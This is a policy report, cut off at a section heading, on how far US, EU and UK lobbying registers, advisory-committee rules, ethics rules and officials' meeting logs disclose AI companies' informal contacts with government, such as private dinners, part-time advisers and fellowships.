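# Do transparency laws in the US, EU and UK reach AI companies' informal access to officials?

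## Four informal channels and four kinds of disclosure rule

Lobbying transparency rules require companies, officials or both to disclose some of the contact between them. Under the United States' Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, lobbyists and their employers register and file quarterly reports. The European Union keeps a public Transparency Register of organisations that seek to influence its institutions. The United Kingdom has had a statutory register of lobbyists since 2014, and its departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) appear in these records, but they also deal with governments informally, and it is much less clear how much of that contact the rules make public.

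Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has dinner with a minister. They talk about their children, and then for half an hour about export controls on chips and the grid connection for a new data centre. Nobody takes notes. The company might have to disclose the conversation if the law treats its chief executive as a lobbyist, and the minister might have to if the law counts a dinner as a meeting. It is also possible that neither has to disclose it.

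### The channels

Informal access means contact between a company and officials outside registered lobbying and formal consultation. Its most familiar channel is private gatherings, which include dinners, receptions, one-to-one meetings and sponsored trips. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts at the start of 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Advocacy came up in 13 of the 17 interviews as one of the industry's most important means of influence in the US. The experts counted salon dinners and other social events as advocacy, along with private meetings and panels. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts corporate influence on AI rules into 27 mechanisms and lists private meetings separately from lobbying. Reporters sometimes publish the guest list, as Isenstadt and Curi did in *Full list of attendees at White House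 AI lunch* (2026).

An unpaid or part-time adviser has less need to arrange a meeting because they already have a place inside government. In the US, a special government employee (SGE) serves, paid or unpaid, for at most 130 days in any 365 and under lighter ethics rules. An SGE can advise on policy while keeping a private job, such as one at an investment fund. European Commissioners also appoint outside experts, as Commission special advisers. A British special adviser, by contrast, is a political appointee who advises a minister as a temporary civil servant, and is more often someone a company wants to meet informally than someone from the company.

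Fellowships also place outsiders in government, but a foundation or company pays their salaries. The fellows are technically trained people who work temporarily in a legislator's office or a ministry. When an employer lends its own staff, the arrangement is usually called a secondment. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said these placements are in demand because government has roles it has no money for or can fill only with third-party funding. A former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because of industry influence, or because people who know the subject are reviewing the drafts.

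Governments appoint company executives to advisory councils and ask for their recommendations. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), a standard from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines such bodies broadly. The definition covers task forces, panels and subgroups, standing or ad hoc, as long as people from outside government take part. Von Knebel, in a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, credits councils with gathering diverse perspectives but sees a problem in deciding who sits on them. A council with public minutes is hardly informal. Problems arise when members' interests stay private, or when a drafting group does a committee's work without being called a committee.

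### What legislators wrote the rules to catch

Lobbyist registers are designed around people who are paid to persuade. The LDA opens with a finding by Congress, quoted in Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant*, that responsible government requires “public awareness of the efforts of paid lobbyists”. The UK register is narrower. It covers only consultant lobbyists, who act for paying clients, and not in-house lobbyists, who work for the company itself. The EU register lists organisations, so the job title of the person who attends a dinner matters less. Even paid influence can fall outside a register. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) put US federal lobbying revenue above $5 billion in the first year of President Trump's second term, a sum that excludes most polling, public relations and strategic advice from former lawmakers.

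Committee rules apply to groups. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires outside advisory groups to have charters, balanced membership, open meetings and public records. It doesn't cover a lone adviser, and a dinner party usually isn't the kind of group Congress had in mind.

Conflict-of-interest rules start with the official's own financial interests. Officials declare their assets and outside jobs. A US president may, by executive order, require appointees to sign an ethics pledge, a promise on gifts, lobbying and conflicts of interest. An ethics waiver gives an official written permission to work on matters that involve his or her own financial interests. Where these documents are public, they show much of what an adviser owns but almost nothing about whom the adviser talks to.

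Diary rules make the office-holder responsible for disclosure, and they are the only one of the four kinds of rule aimed at the meeting itself. UK departments, for instance, publish transparency returns that list ministers' and senior officials' meetings, gifts, hospitality and travel. Published diaries are rarer than lobbying registers. According to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), 67% of its member countries had a public lobbying register in 2025, while only 12 of the 60 or so countries surveyed published ministers' agendas online. Diaries also omit letters, social media campaigns and money for third parties, so the OECD prefers to see them alongside a register, which lets outsiders check one against the other.

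The disclosure rules only partly match the channels. Committee rules cover councils, conflict-of-interest rules cover advisers, and officials' diaries cover dinners in the jurisdictions that keep such diaries. No rule is specific to fellowship placements. A fellow paid by a foundation is not a professional lobbyist or a committee member, and might not legally count as an official.

### Five questions for any contact

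A rule reaches a contact when it obliges someone to publish who met whom, when and about what. It reaches the contact partly when some of these are missing. Five questions settle the matter:

1. Must the person report?
2. Does the contact count?
3. Does the rule cover the official?
4. What does the published entry say?
5. Does anyone enforce the duty?

The OECD's figures suggest that a disclosure rule can cover a contact without making it visible. All 29 countries with a working register require the lobbyist's name or organisation, but only 17 require the type of lobbying, 12 the particular law or regulation at stake, and seven the money spent. Enforcement also varies. Thirteen OECD member countries, 54% of those with a register, reported that their supervisory body had carried out at least one investigation in the latest full year.

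If the dinner takes place in London, the chief executive need not report it, because he or she has no paying client, but the minister must. The campaign group Transparency International UK (2024) explains that, under the ministerial code, ministers should tell their departments about any discussion of official business, including at social occasions, and the departments publish the information quarterly. The minister must therefore report the half-hour on data centres but not the talk about children, and the minister judges where one ended and the other began.

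That duty covers ministers, and departments publish similar details for permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run them. If a special adviser attends the dinner instead, the public may learn about the meal but not the conversation, because releases such as the Cabinet Office's *Special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures* (2026) cover only the items in the title. A minister's entry gives the company's name and a short phrase for the purpose, which need not mention export controls. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) puts the maximum fine under the lobbying register at £7,500, and it falls on lobbyists. A minister who forgets to declare a dinner answers to the prime minister. On paper, the British rules therefore reach this dinner, though only partly if the entry is vague.

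The same dinner with a cabinet secretary in Washington would probably leave less of a public record. The company's lobbying reports might list AI among several topics, but Hillier could not tell from a filing made on Microsoft's behalf which topics mattered most or whom in Congress the lobbyists had spoken to. A chief executive who spends little of the working week lobbying is unlikely to count as a lobbyist, and no general US statute requires a cabinet secretary to publish a diary. In Brussels, the Commission publishes its members' meetings with outside organisations, so disclosure depends largely on the official's rank and on whether a dinner counts as a meeting.

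### Why publish, and why talk in private

Publishing lobbying records lets outsiders see who gets heard. In Scotland, lobbyists reported 103 AI-related meetings with ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament from 2022 onwards. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) classed 63% of them as advocacy for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and 9% as discussions of its risks. That classification requires a record of what was discussed.

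Another reason is that companies may say different things in public and in private. Wei and colleagues note that many industry players who support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. If so, public statements are a poor guide to what officials hear, and a log that gives only a topic would not show the difference either.

Both reflect the worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this tendency is stronger where innovation is fast, where the industry knows far more than the regulator and where a few firms hold most of the resources, and AI has all of these features. Another concern is public trust. In a 2023 OECD survey, 43% of people thought it likely that their government would accept a corporation's demands even if the resulting policy harmed society. The UK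 Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* (October 2026) begins its case with trust in politicians, which is now among the lowest in Western Europe. Publication would not necessarily restore trust, and might well lower it if a minister's diary were full of meetings with AI companies.

Officials need technical advice that they often cannot produce themselves. Von Knebel points out that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private employers pay more, and that some kinds of understanding may be possible only for people close to frontier development. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable for similar reasons. Some of this advice has to be private. A company that wants to warn a ministry about a flaw in an unreleased model, or explain why an export rule fails to achieve its purpose, may have to describe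 products that its competitors want to know about. The OECD treats lobbying as legitimate and accepts exemptions from disclosure for market-sensitive information and where confidentiality serves the public interest.

Most of this supports keeping the content of a conversation private. It is a much weaker reason to keep the meeting itself private, since an entry with a company's name, a date and the words "export controls" reveals no trade secret. The harder cases are meetings whose very existence is sensitive, such as a visit from a company's security team the week after a breach. Delayed publication or a narrow exemption would deal with most of these. On the other side, von Knebel warns that public accountability suffers if private firms become the only judges of what regulators need to know, even if their advice is good.

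### Disclosed, lawful, influential

Arguments about access often conflate whether a contact was disclosed, whether it was lawful and whether it changed anything, though the answers often differ. In *The 700 freebies*, Geoghegan (2026) counted more than 700 occasions since 2024 on which UK special advisers had accepted hospitality from companies, trade associations and lobbying firms with an interest in government policy. The hospitality was within the rules and the advisers declared all of it, as required, so the public knows who paid, but there is no record of what anyone discussed. Downing Street defended the adviser with the most declarations by saying that his job naturally involved meeting business leaders. That may be true, but it doesn't show what they told him.

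If the same adviser had met the same companies in his office, without lunch, he would have had nothing to declare, and the meetings would have been undisclosed but within the rules. An official can also comply with disclosure rules and still break the law, by listing shares on a public form and then working on a matter that affects their value.

Influence is the hardest to establish. Wei and colleagues use "capture" only for cases where industry influence produces a policy against the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think US AI policy had reached that point, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. A contact missing from the record shows that the record is incomplete, but not whether anyone behaved badly or a minister changed her mind.

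### What the evidence can bear

The text of a rule sets out what someone must publish, but it doesn't show whether anyone complies. Court rulings help clarify disputed terms, such as what makes a group a committee, but only in cases that someone had the standing and money to bring.

Counts from official records are best read as a minimum. Transparency International UK thinks the true number of AI lobbying meetings is almost certainly higher than its count. A rising count may mean that officials are holding more meetings or only that they are describing them more fully. Interviews can reveal what the records leave out, but they have their own bias. Wei and colleagues, for example, approached nobody who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

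Released government documents can expose a contact missing from the official log. But a freedom of information (FOI) request, a legal request for unpublished government records, can only produce what somebody wrote down. openDemocracy's *‘No records’ from meetings between top officials and Mandelson’s lobbying firm* reports that the UK government said nobody had taken notes at several of the meetings. Logs can also change after publication. *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions* (Corderoy and Geoghegan, 2026) describes an entry that a ministry first published as official business and then called party-political, before the entry disappeared.

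Press reports of single cases show that something happened, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it happens, because reporters pick the striking cases. Birhane and colleagues, who worked from 100 news articles, say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

Ireland's stricter public register, lobbying.ie, offers a rough comparison. OpenAI's return there records one virtual meeting and between two and five other meetings on a single subject, including a visit to the company's San Francisco headquarters by a delegation led by Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister. Similar rules in the UK or US might reveal similar contacts, though OpenAI may behave differently in those countries.

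## What US rules require to be disclosed

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) in 1995 because the law it replaced had missed most of Washington's lobbyists. In practice, that 1946 law covered only people who spent most of their time in direct contact with members of Congress. A U.S. Congress report on the 1995 bill cited government auditors' finding from four years earlier that almost 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organisations in the directory *Washington Representatives* had not registered. The auditors interviewed a small sample of the unregistered, and three-quarters of those interviewed dealt with federal legislation and contacted both members and their staff.

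The LDA casts a wider net, but whether it catches someone still depends largely on how they divide their working time.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021) defines a lobbyist as someone a client employs or retains for pay to do work that includes more than one lobbying contact. Lobbying must also take up at least 20% of the time the person works for that client over a three-month period. For in-house staff, the client is the employer.

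A lobbying contact is any spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulations, executive orders, government policy, contracts or Senate-confirmed nominations. Social occasions are not exempt, so discussing export controls with an official over dinner counts. Under the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), phoning one official in the morning and another in the afternoon is enough to meet the two-contact threshold. Time spent on research and preparation for a contact counts towards the 20% threshold.

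Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. A company with in-house lobbyists need not register if its lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less a quarter, and a lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less. The statute sets these thresholds at $10,000 and $2,500 but adjusts them for inflation every four years. The current amounts date from January 2025 and will stand until January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026). A large AI company would pass $16,000 with part of one employee's salary, so whether it must register depends almost entirely on the 20% test.

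A person must also be paid to count as a lobbyist. An investor who holds shares in an AI company but has no position there and takes no fee can therefore argue the company's case to a senator every week without becoming a lobbyist.

### Which officials, and which conversations

In the executive branch, covered officials are the president, the vice president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, the most senior officials in departments and agencies, generals and admirals, and political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs (Schedule C). Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered. An AI company's engineers can therefore talk for months with a career scientist at a federal testing laboratory without making a lobbying contact.

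In Congress, by contrast, nearly everyone in a member's office counts as a covered official. The definition includes "any other individual functioning in the capacity of an employee", which seems to include a fellow paid by an outside funder. The same phrase appears for the Executive Office of the President, so an unpaid White House adviser is probably covered too. In both cases, the LDA treats the adviser or fellow as someone lobbyists might contact, and doesn't require disclosure of what they say to their colleagues in government.

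Companies that already calculate their lobbying costs for tax purposes may instead use the tax code's definition of executive-branch lobbying, which covers more kinds of activity but fewer officials. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House warn that this may leave fewer people listed as lobbyists.

The statute then lists 19 exceptions, several of which matter for AI companies:

- A request for a meeting is not a lobbying contact, as long as it makes no attempt to influence the official.
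- Written information is exempt if an official asked for it specifically.
- Communications that a government contract requires are exempt, though an attempt to win a new contract or change policy is not.
- Anything said in the course of serving on an advisory committee subject to FACA is exempt.
- So are testimony to Congress, and speeches and articles available to the public.

The exception for written answers is probably the most useful to a company with technical expertise. If a congressional aide asks how a draft clause on model testing would affect the company, and the company emails back four pages, that reply is not a lobbying contact, although it might influence the bill more than any dinner would. If the company's policy director gave the same answer aloud, it would be a lobbying contact. Exempt communications can still count toward a person's 20% threshold when they support a later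 lobbying contact, so a policy director who writes many such replies may reach the threshold anyway.

### What the company files

An organisation registers on form LD-1, then reports its lobbying every quarter on form LD-2 and certain contributions twice a year on form LD-203, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress.

The LD-2 contains:

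- the organisation's lobbying expenses, or a lobbying firm's income from the client, to the nearest $10,000
- the general issue area and the specific issues, with bill numbers where possible
- the houses of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted
- the names of the lobbyists who worked on each issue
- any interest a foreign entity has in those issues.

The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House want an entry that a member of the public can understand without looking up the bill, so a bill number alone is not enough. The entry could, for example, name the part of a defence spending bill that the client cares about. That is more detail than many meeting logs give.

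But the form has no field for which officials the lobbyists met, the dates, or what anyone said. The filer doesn't have to state whether the company supported the bill. If an LD-2 lists "Department of Commerce" and "export controls on advanced chips", the reader can't tell whether a lobbyist sent one email to a junior appointee or met the secretary six times. The LDA therefore discloses one side's name, a three-month window and a subject, which only partly meets the test of who met whom, when and about what.

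The LD-203 is in some ways more revealing. Registered organisations and their lobbyists must report the date and amount of any payment for an event that honours a covered official, along with the official's name. They must also report payments towards a conference, retreat or similar event that an official holds. If an AI company pays for a gala dinner where a senator receives an award, there is therefore a fairly good record of it. An ordinary dinner with the same senator does not fall under these headings if there is no award and no official is the host. The form also does not require filers to report what was discussed.

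The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House review filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) and write to anyone who seems to be in breach. If they get no adequate reply within 60 days, they notify the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt one can bring up to five years in prison. The maximum penalties are heavy, but the LDA has no special record-keeping rules, so a company that puts an executive's lobbying at 15% of working time may have only a good-faith estimate to support that figure.

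### A quarter in hours

At a hypothetical AI company where everyone works 40 hours a week, a 13-week quarter has 520 working hours, so the 20% threshold is 104 hours. The chief executive spends 5% of the quarter dealing with officials, including preparation, and the policy director spends 40%. Both meet covered officials several times.

| | Chief executive | Policy director |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on lobbying | 26 | 208 |
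| Counts as a lobbyist | No | Yes |
| Name in the quarterly report | No | Yes |
| Issues and agencies in the report | Only if a lobbyist also dealt with them | Yes |
| Cost in the report | Yes, within the total | Yes, within the total |

Twenty-six hours is enough for thirteen two-hour dinners with cabinet secretaries, none of which would appear in the company's report. If only the chief executive spoke to the Department of Energy about power for data centres, the company could lawfully leave out both the department and the subject, because the statute requires it to report only the issues and agencies that its lobbyists dealt with.

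The company does report what it spends on lobbying, but only as a rounded total that readers can't break down by person or expense. Suppose the chief executive earns $1 million a year and the policy director $400,000, and their lobbying time costs the company $12,500 and $40,000 for the quarter. With $5,000 for travel, the total is $57,500, which the company rounds to $60,000. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give a similar example, in which a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract. The contractor reports the cost of the ticket and a share of his pay, but not his name.

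Because the test is a proportion, working longer hours raises the limit. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week could spend up to 155 hours a quarter on lobbying without reaching the limit.

Without the policy director, the company might not have to register at all. The official guidance describes a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, whatever the client pays. By the same logic, six executives who each spent 15% of their time on lobbying would put in 468 hours in a quarter, nearly a full-time job, and the company would have no lobbyist to report. If it hired an outside firm, that firm would normally register and name the company as its client, but its report would cover only its own lobbyists' work, not the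 executives' dinners.

### When advice has to be public

FACA requires much more disclosure but covers far fewer contacts. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) defines an advisory committee as any committee, board, council, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice or recommendations. The regulations limit "uses" to groups that the government actually manages or controls. A later section covers how courts have read the definition.

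A group that fits the definition can't meet until it has filed a charter stating its purpose, expected costs and the official it reports to. Its members' points of view must be fairly balanced. A federal officer must call or approve each meeting and attend it. Meetings are open to the public unless the president or the agency's head gives written reasons for closing them. Even closed meetings need detailed minutes that list those present and describe each matter discussed. Most committees expire after two years unless renewed.

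The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees the advisory committee system. Its *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) replaced the detailed regulations on 16 December 2025. The current text, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least seven days ahead. The previous version required 15 days. The chair has 90 days to certify the minutes. Agencies *should* post them online if the committee has a website, but the statute guarantees only that the public can inspect and copy them at an office, which doesn't require an FOI request.

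A council of AI executives that falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) must disclose who attended its meetings, when they met, and what they discussed. Executive Order 12866 is one of the few other US rules that require all three. It requires the White House office that reviews draft regulations to keep a public log of its meetings and calls with outsiders about those drafts.

Three exclusions considerably narrow what FACA covers. One exempts committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. A single outside member is enough to lose this exemption, as Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, written for the Congressional Research Service. Special government employees (SGEs) serve temporarily, so a committee that includes one should not qualify.

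The exclusion for individual advice is much wider. The regulations don't cover roundtables, workshops, listening sessions, meetings with one person, or meetings with small groups of experts who don't meet regularly or make collective recommendations. They also don't cover meetings with existing bodies, such as trade associations, that present a view they have already formed. A cabinet secretary can meet ten AI executives together and ask each what the government should do about chip exports, without having to give public notice or release minutes. If the ten met every month and submitted a joint paper, they would probably count as a committee. Officials can therefore avoid the notice and minutes requirements by not asking the group to agree on its advice.

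Subcommittees are the most contested of the three, because the statute's definition includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup". GSA reads this to mean a subgroup that itself advises the government. Its *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) dropped an earlier rule that had applied some of FACA's duties to subcommittees. GSA reasoned that a group either is an advisory committee, with all the duties, or is not, and that a subcommittee reporting only to its parent committee is not.

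The current regulations keep that reading, but a subcommittee must follow the ordinary rules on notice and open meetings if it advises an agency directly or if its parent committee will adopt its work without further deliberation. The regulations don't specify how much deliberation is enough. A drafting group of company staff could write a council's report in private over six months, and an hour's discussion by the full council might be enough. Members may also meet privately to gather information and analyse issues before a public session, as long as they don't deliberate.

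The LDA exempts what a company's lobbyist says on a FACA committee, presumably because the committee's own minutes will record it. A subcommittee outside FACA has no such minutes. The LDA's exception, read literally, shouldn't apply there either, but the LDA would cover the remarks only if the speaker is a lobbyist and a covered official is in the room. FACA covers only the executive branch, so a senator who gathers AI executives behind closed doors has no duties under it.

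### Part-time officials and their interests

Congress created the SGE category in 1962. According to *Special Government Employees*, Congress wanted conflict-of-interest rules for temporary experts but concluded that few would serve if they had to give up their private careers. The 130-day limit, set in *18 USC 202*, averages two and a half days a week over a year.

An agency has to estimate in advance how many days an adviser will serve, according to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) guidance *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (2007). SGE status therefore depends on what the agency expects when it makes the appointment. Part of a day counts as a whole day, though OGE lets agencies ignore days with only trivial activity. An adviser who worked one hour every weekday would use up the 130-day allowance in 26 weeks. Agencies have no general duty to publish the estimate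 or the running count, so outsiders mostly have to guess from public appearances whether an adviser has exceeded the limit.

Several restrictions are lighter for SGEs. The one that matters most for fellows, the criminal law that bars officials from taking outside pay for government work, does not apply to SGEs. SGEs may also represent private clients before the government on more matters than regular employees can, although the limits on this tighten once they have served more than 60 days at an agency in the past year.

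The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for an official to take part in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of an outside employer. The official who made the appointment can waive this bar after finding, in writing, that the interest is not substantial enough to affect the person's service. For special government employees on Federal Advisory Committee Act committees, the agency can instead certify that its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Office of Government Ethics regulations also let these committee members work, without an individual waiver, on general policy that affects their employer along with the rest of its industry. Some members sit as representatives of an industry, and these rules don't apply to them because they are not government employees.

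The public can obtain a waiver by asking the agency that granted it, which may black out information exempt under FOI law. The statute doesn't require the agency to publish waivers unprompted, so people have to know or suspect that one exists before they can request it. That is easy enough with a well-known adviser, such as the investor David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI as an SGE, but may be harder with an obscure one.

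Financial disclosure reports are either public or confidential. Officials in senior posts, which the rules define mainly by pay, file a public report of their assets, income, debts and outside positions if they expect to serve more than 60 days in a calendar year. Most other SGEs file a confidential report, which the agency's ethics staff can read but the public can't. Unpaid advisers will often fall into this group, however influential they are. OGE's director can also, in unusual circumstances, waive the public filing requirement for an SGE who serves fewer than 130 days in a calendar year and whose services the government specially needs, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special waiver of public reporting requirements*.

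### Ethics pledges from Obama to Trump

Presidents have supplemented the statutes with ethics pledges for their appointees. President Obama's Executive Order 13490, signed on January 21, 2009, required appointees to refuse gifts from registered lobbyists and, for two years, to stay out of matters involving their former employers or clients. Former lobbyists also had to avoid issues on which they had recently lobbied. In January 2017, President Trump replaced this order with Executive Order 13770, which included a five-year ban on lobbying one's former agency. He revoked it as he left office. President Biden's Executive Order 13989, signed in January 2021, restored much of Obama's pledge. It also limited payments from former employers for entering government and restricted appointees from helping others lobby behind the scenes after leaving.

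All three orders covered full-time political appointees. The Office of Government Ethics interpreted this as excluding special government employees, so the pledges never bound the part-time advisers who keep a private job.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. He appears not to have replaced it, which would mean that no presidential ethics pledge is in force in December 2026. This changes nothing for SGEs. A full-time appointee who arrives from an AI company no longer faces a two-year bar on matters involving that company, though a separate ethics regulation still restricts such work for the first year. A smaller loss is that the public no longer gets pledge waivers, which named appointees and the matters they could work on. All three administrations released them, though the first Trump White House did so only after a dispute with OGE.

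In June 2010 Obama also told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees, in a memorandum that the U.S. Code reprints beneath the text of FACA. In the example above, the ban would have excluded the policy director at 40% but not the chief executive at 5%. In 2014 the White House budget office narrowed the ban to people who serve in an individual capacity, so lobbyists could again sit as representatives of an industry.

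The memorandum discouraged anyone who wanted a committee seat from registering as a lobbyist, which gave executives near the 20% threshold a reason to stay below it. It's hard to know how many people stayed below it for that reason.

### White House visitor logs

Visitor logs are the closest thing to a general rule for disclosing officials' meetings at the top of the US government, but no statute requires the White House to publish them. The Secret Service collects the data to screen visitors, and whether it is released has depended on the president.

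The Obama administration agreed to publish White House visitor logs in September 2009, when it settled a watchdog group's lawsuits. It released them in monthly batches, usually three to four months after the visits, and had published nearly six million records by the time it left office. It withheld records of the first family's personal guests, visits with national security implications and a small number of especially sensitive meetings, such as interviews with possible Supreme Court nominees. In April 2017 the Trump administration ended the practice, citing security and visitors' privacy. The Biden administration resumed publication in May 2021, again as a voluntary policy with similar exceptions. The second Trump administration is again keeping the logs private.

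Courts have mostly let presidents treat these logs as presidential records, which ordinary FOI requests can't reach. The Presidential Records Act opens such records to requests five years after a president leaves office, though some categories can stay closed for up to 12 years. Logs from Trump's first term became open to requests in January 2026. Logs from the current term will open to requests in January 2034, too late to be of much use in a dispute over a 2026 chip rule.

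Even in the years when the White House published its visitor logs, they recorded only some contacts. Each entry gave the visitor's name, the person visited, and the time and place of the appointment. Entries did not give the visitor's employer and rarely gave a subject, so readers had to work out whether a name belonged to the head of an AI company or to someone else with the same name. The logs covered only people who entered through the White House gates, so they omitted video calls and meetings held elsewhere, such as dinner at a nearby restaurant.

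## What EU and UK rules require to be disclosed

Unlike the US, the EU and the UK have standing rules that require senior officials to publish their meetings. The EU's rule requires more detail, while the UK's covers conversations at social occasions more directly. Their lobbying registers are also very different.

### The EU's Transparency Register

The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) is a deal between the European Commission, which proposes EU law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which amend and pass it. The Council represents national governments. The agreement binds these institutions, not the companies that lobby them. Its title calls the Transparency Register mandatory, while the register's *Guidelines* call registration voluntary. Both descriptions are roughly right, because nobody has to register, but the institutions have promised to make certain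 kinds of access conditional on it, and a large AI company would find it hard to lobby in Brussels without that access.

A company must join the Transparency Register before it can meet a Commissioner or a member of their cabinet (private office of political and policy aides). It must also be registered to speak at a public hearing of a parliamentary committee, hold a long-term pass to Parliament's buildings or take part in intergroups, which are informal cross-party groups of members. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2022) also lists membership of Commission expert groups as requiring registration.

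The EU register covers interest representatives, meaning any person, company or group, formal or informal, whose activities aim to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions. These activities include meetings, conferences, position papers, commissioned research and public campaigns. The EU rules have no equivalent of the LDA's 20% threshold or minimum spend. A chief executive who devotes 5% of their time in a quarter to lobbying does not count as a lobbyist under the LDA, but under the EU rules the company would have to register before that person's first meeting with a Commissioner.

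A company on the EU register publishes the name of the person in charge of its EU relations, the laws and policies it wants to influence, the expert groups it belongs to and the people who hold passes to Parliament. It estimates its lobbying staff in full-time equivalents and gives its annual lobbying costs as a bracket, such as €200,000 to €299,999. It must also name each lobbying firm it pays and give a cost bracket for each. The company updates this information once a year. None of it covers individual meetings, so the register alone does not show whom the company met or when.

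The agreement does not count it as lobbying when a company answers a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise, or makes a submission under a contract with an institution. It also excludes people who act in a strictly personal capacity, which might include a wealthy investor who argues for lighter AI rules only on his own behalf. The relevant exclusion for dinners covers "spontaneous meetings, meetings of a purely private or social character", wording that the Commission copied into its own rules on meetings.

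The register's secretariat, which the three institutions staff jointly, checks entries and investigates complaints. If a registrant breaks the code of conduct, for instance by giving misleading information, and doesn't correct the breach, the secretariat can remove its entry and bar it from registering again for up to two years. The secretariat can't impose fines, and it can only remove organisations that have registered. Still, losing access to Commissioners for two years could hurt a large AI company far more than the £7,500 maximum fine under the British register.

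### Meetings with the Commission

Two decisions of 4 December 2024, which have applied since 1 January 2025, govern what the Commission publishes about its meetings. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* covers Commissioners and their cabinets. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* covers managers, from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit, and bars them too from meeting unregistered interest representatives. Previously, only Commissioners, cabinets and directors-general had to publish their meetings, about 400 people according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*. When the European Parliament welcomed the 2021 agreement, it regretted that the agreement covered only the most senior staff and asked the institutions to include heads of unit in any revision.

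For each meeting, the official must publish the date, place and subject, along with their own name and the organisation's. Someone must also take minutes that record the main points, each side's positions and any conclusions. All of this goes online within two weeks. The names of the organisation's representatives are withheld because they count as personal data under the decisions. A reader might learn that an AI company met a Commissioner on 3 March and objected to a particular testing rule, but not whether its chief executive or a junior policy officer made the objection. These disclosures are still more detailed than anything the LDA or the British returns require.

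Both decisions define a meeting as an encounter "organised at the initiative of" either side to discuss an issue of EU policy or legislation. Using the agreement's words, they exempt spontaneous, private and social encounters. The register's guidelines describe a spontaneous meeting as an "unplanned or non-scheduled encounter". So a Commissioner who runs into an AI executive in an airport lounge does not have to publish the encounter, even if they discuss the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The guidelines offer no similar explanation of "private or social".

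A dinner could count as a meeting or as a social occasion, depending on its purpose. If the company invites the Commissioner to discuss data centres over a meal, the dinner is a meeting because it was organised to discuss policy. If an old friend invites the Commissioner to a birthday dinner, and the Commissioner happens to be seated next to someone who runs an AI company, the evening is social. The difficult case is a dinner arranged as a social occasion that ends up including half an hour on export controls. It isn't *purely* social, so the exemption doesn't clearly apply, but nobody organised it to discuss policy, so it may not meet the definition of a meeting. The decisions have no fallback for this case, such as a duty to report the policy discussion afterwards.

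The exemption for expertise may matter more to AI companies than the one for dinners. It covers meetings held so that a company can answer a direct and specific request from the Commission. The LDA has a similar exception, but only for written answers. If the Commission asks a developer to explain in person how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, the meeting needs no entry or minutes, and the developer may well also give its opinion of the testing rules. Read strictly, the exemption stops at that point, but nobody outside the room could tell. Meetings that are part of an administrative procedure under EU law, such as a competition case, are also exempt.

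The duty also doesn't cover staff below head of unit. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, employs lawyers and technical specialists at that level. A desk officer there can meet a company without publishing anything, and the decisions don't require the company to be on the register. If the head of unit joins them, the full duty applies. Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament who approves of the new rules, wants the ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists to cover all Commission staff who work on political matters. An outsider who suspects such a meeting has to request documents under the EU's access law, which helps only if the desk officer wrote something down.

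Freund also doubts the rules will have any effect without proper enforcement. Neither decision sets a penalty for an official who publishes late or not at all.

### Parliament, the Council and the Commission's outside advisers

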